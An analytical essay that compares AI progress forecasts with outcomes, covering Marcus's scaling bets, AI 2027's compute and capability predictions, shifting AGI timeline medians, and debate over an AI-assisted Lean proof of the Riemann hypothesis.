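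Marcus has also made at least one prediction that could clearly be proved wrong. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In late 2024 prominent people in the industry began making some of the same points as Marcus. Marcus quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that scaling laws were empirical observations rather than physical laws and that some skepticism was healthy. He pointed to the reasoning a model does while in use as the next thing to scale.

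Andreessen's statement about capabilities proved wrong almost at once. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. The narrower claim, that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than companies had hoped, held up much better. Some people who expected AGI to arrive soon also accepted it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and named "the pretraining slowdown" as one of the events that had shaped his view.

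Elon Musk called Grok 3 the smartest AI on Earth and said xAI had used 15 times as much compute for it as for Grok 2, but users soon found errors in basic mathematics and spelling. This disappointed people who had expected a larger model to be free of basic errors. The errors do not refute the scaling laws, because no scaling law predicted that they would disappear. The published constants imply that halving the removable loss of a model like Chinchilla takes about 100 times as much compute. At that rate, 15 times as much compute removes only about a third of it.

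Companies' later actions are better evidence than anyone's statements. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated, though with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's in the year after its release. If this is right, companies had found better uses for their compute than scaling up the same training method, which is roughly what Marcus had argued they would need to do.

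Those other uses worked, but less well than some had expected. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes, a gap of about eight months at that year's doubling rate. Progress was still somewhat faster than the historical trend, so extending that trend would have given a more accurate forecast than expecting progress to stall or accelerate sharply.

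### How AI 2027's numbers turned out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted the world's stock of AI chips at the end of each year, in H100-equivalents, among other quantities. Epoch AI has since estimated most of these quantities for 2025, so those predictions can be checked.

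| Quantity | Dean's figure, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Growth during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, on a rough projection |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.3 million | About 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
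| Spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | $0.7–1.1 trillion, depending on what the banks count |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI, late November) |

(The figure of 1.3 million extends Dean's starting point of about 500,000 in March 2025 at the forecast growth rate of 3.4-fold a year. The 6.7 million follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025.)

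The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% below the number of chips sold. Dean started from a higher stock and expected slower growth than Epoch AI's figures imply, and these errors partly canceled. If "available" chips means running chips, the forecast was 13–50% too high. Either way, it was a good forecast over nine months. Dean underestimated both growth and company spending, even though the scenario is famous for its aggressive dates.

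Its predictions about capability were less accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with the outcomes and estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to about 75%. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

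Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which left many choices to them, including which curve to compare the time horizon with. At 80% reliability, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The summary figure also depends on the method. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. They disclosed all of this and chose the less flattering figure for their headline.

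### Later dates, then earlier ones

Newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the people behind *AI 2027* had delayed their predicted date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that 2027 had been only the most likely single year when the scenario came out. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were already later. The two can differ because AGI could arrive much later than the most likely year but not much earlier. Here are the medians for two of them, by the date of the forecast:

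| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland changed his forecast in 2022 after the surprising results on MATH and MMLU. In 2025 both moved their forecasts to later dates. The newspapers reported the direction correctly but confused the most likely years with the medians.

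In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, but their dates hardly changed.

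The large move came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

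If METR's estimate is right, the 4% badly underestimated progress, and by the rule that applies to Marcus it counts as a miss. That estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it. Lifland's median moved four years later in nine months, and then his forecast moved several years earlier in the next ten. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but shifts this large suggest that any single date from such a process is much less certain than it looks.

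### Predictions by company leaders and other researchers

Some well-known predictions of fast progress have failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Nautilus noted that six years later no radiologist had lost their job to AI. In 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", but that did not happen in 2025.

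Other predictions have proved more accurate than their critics expected. The same essay mocked Sam Altman of OpenAI for claiming that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Chatbots now do both, though not always well. Altman also said that computers would "think", a prediction that nobody can score as right or wrong.

Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and that date is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would be clearly false by the middle of that year, and noted that Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought the event was. It also predicted that by early 2027 models would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full workday. METR's 50% time horizon had already reached 27 hours by November 2026. The comparison is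 loose because METR's tasks are tidier than an engineer's real work, but Redwood Research's skeptical forecast may prove too low even before Anthropic's date arrives.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed the predictions she had made in January. Her forecast of the time horizon already looked too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she first concluded that this prediction had failed, but on checking she found the outcome ambiguous, which shows that even a careful forecaster can write a prediction that is hard to score.

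### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, and the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs the next day and confirmed every step.

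Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Days before one was announced, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. But there had been hints, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at dinner the night before the announcement he advised against assuming that a proof was still years away, since AI had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical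 line.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a step toward AGI. He argued that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have no comparable resources. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue over Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

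Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, took almost the opposite view. He pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. One could suspect that earlier results came from famous problems that happened to suit AI, but this is harder to argue for a problem chosen beforehand. He expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Häggström, a mathematician, agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research.

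Both sides can quote Alpöge's letter about how much he contributed. He had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler problem, and he guided the work to the right setting. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In one step, Claude proposed a chain of operations whose length grew with the square root of the quantity under study. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. It counts against Marcus's remark that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, though Marcus was speaking two days after the announcement. The step does not show that Claude could have found the right setting without Alpöge.

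The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and operate computers. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but someone or something still has to find them. Sutton also draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same match, that general methods using more computation eventually outperform others. Yet Marcus has a good reply to the argument about warning signs. People chose the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign because a human would need very broad ability to prove it, and many once thought the same about chess.

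The proof is strong evidence that AI is advancing very fast in mathematics, but weak evidence that mathematical ability carries over to open-ended work. Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a proof by the end of 2026 had a 5% chance if AI was advancing very fast in mathematics and a 0.5% chance if it was advancing slowly. The proof is then ten times as likely under fast progress, so someone who started at 50% on fast progress should move to 91%. Now suppose the chance was 5% if mathematical ability carries over to open-ended work and 4% if it does not. Someone who started at 50% on that question should move only to 56%.

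Yudkowsky accepts that the methods work best where a test exists, so much of the disagreement is about AI research itself. It is easy to test whether a model trains faster, but harder to test whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful. If gains in the testable part of AI research are enough to speed up progress in all areas, it offers little reassurance that the methods are limited to checkable fields, as Marcus argues.

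### How far a record supports the next step

A long record is a reason to expect a trend to continue, and a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts a number on it. If a trend has held for n years and nothing else is known, the chance that it holds for m more is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By 2025, training compute had grown rapidly for 15 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 94% chance that this growth will continue for one more year and a 76% chance that it will continue for five. But the rule treats the years as separate trials, although the same few companies and investors drove the growth in many of them. It also leaves out other relevant knowledge, such as how much of the world's chip supply one training run can use.

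The answer also depends on how the trend is defined. In 2020, scaling meant larger models, more text and more pretraining compute. By 2025, companies also used the word for reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which OpenAI first released as a product in September 2024. Someone who counts only these newer methods has a record of about two years by late 2026, and the rule gives a 38% chance that the trend will continue for five more years, instead of 76%. Defenders of scaling often cite the 15-year record when they argue for methods that are two years old. They can reasonably answer that each new method has let companies turn more compute into better results, but that is a claim about invention as well as compute.

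Critics have changed their definitions too. In the title of a 2022 essay, Marcus said that deep learning was hitting a wall. In 2025 he wrote that "pure scaling" had failed, and in another essay that year he said he was criticizing the belief that scaling language models would by itself produce general intelligence. Few people now defend that belief, but it is not clear how many held it in so pure a form. His favorite example is a 2022 message in which Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" But de Freitas went on to ask for models that were safer and more compute-efficient as well as bigger.

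Each side remembers its successes better than its failures. In 2025 Marcus reprinted two paragraphs that he presented as central to his 2022 essay, in which he argued that the tests measure the wrong thing and that scaling laws might not last. He left out the next paragraph, where he wrote that scaling had started to falter on reasoning and common sense. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he took credit for the phrase "diminishing returns", which comes from the omitted paragraph. After the Riemann proof, he cited his 2024 prediction about mathematics but did not mention the rebuke from that September. His opponents quote the essay's title and the rebuke, but seldom his correct prediction about fields where answers can be checked. They also rarely mention the date Musk predicted or Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

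Accurate short-term forecasts do not settle the larger argument either, because someone can predict next year's scores well and still be badly wrong about what they will lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%). They expected $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the actual figure. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

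No one has a track record on AGI itself, because no such prediction has yet come true. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few forecasts have been resolved to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. They also report that rewording a survey question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

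A single success can also distort expectations. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the probability on betting markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. Anthropic's date for extremely capable AI is early 2027, and both Marcus's bet and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% forecast resolve at the end of that year. The bet will have a winner, but the forecast can't be proved right or wrong, because either outcome is compatible with any probability in that range.
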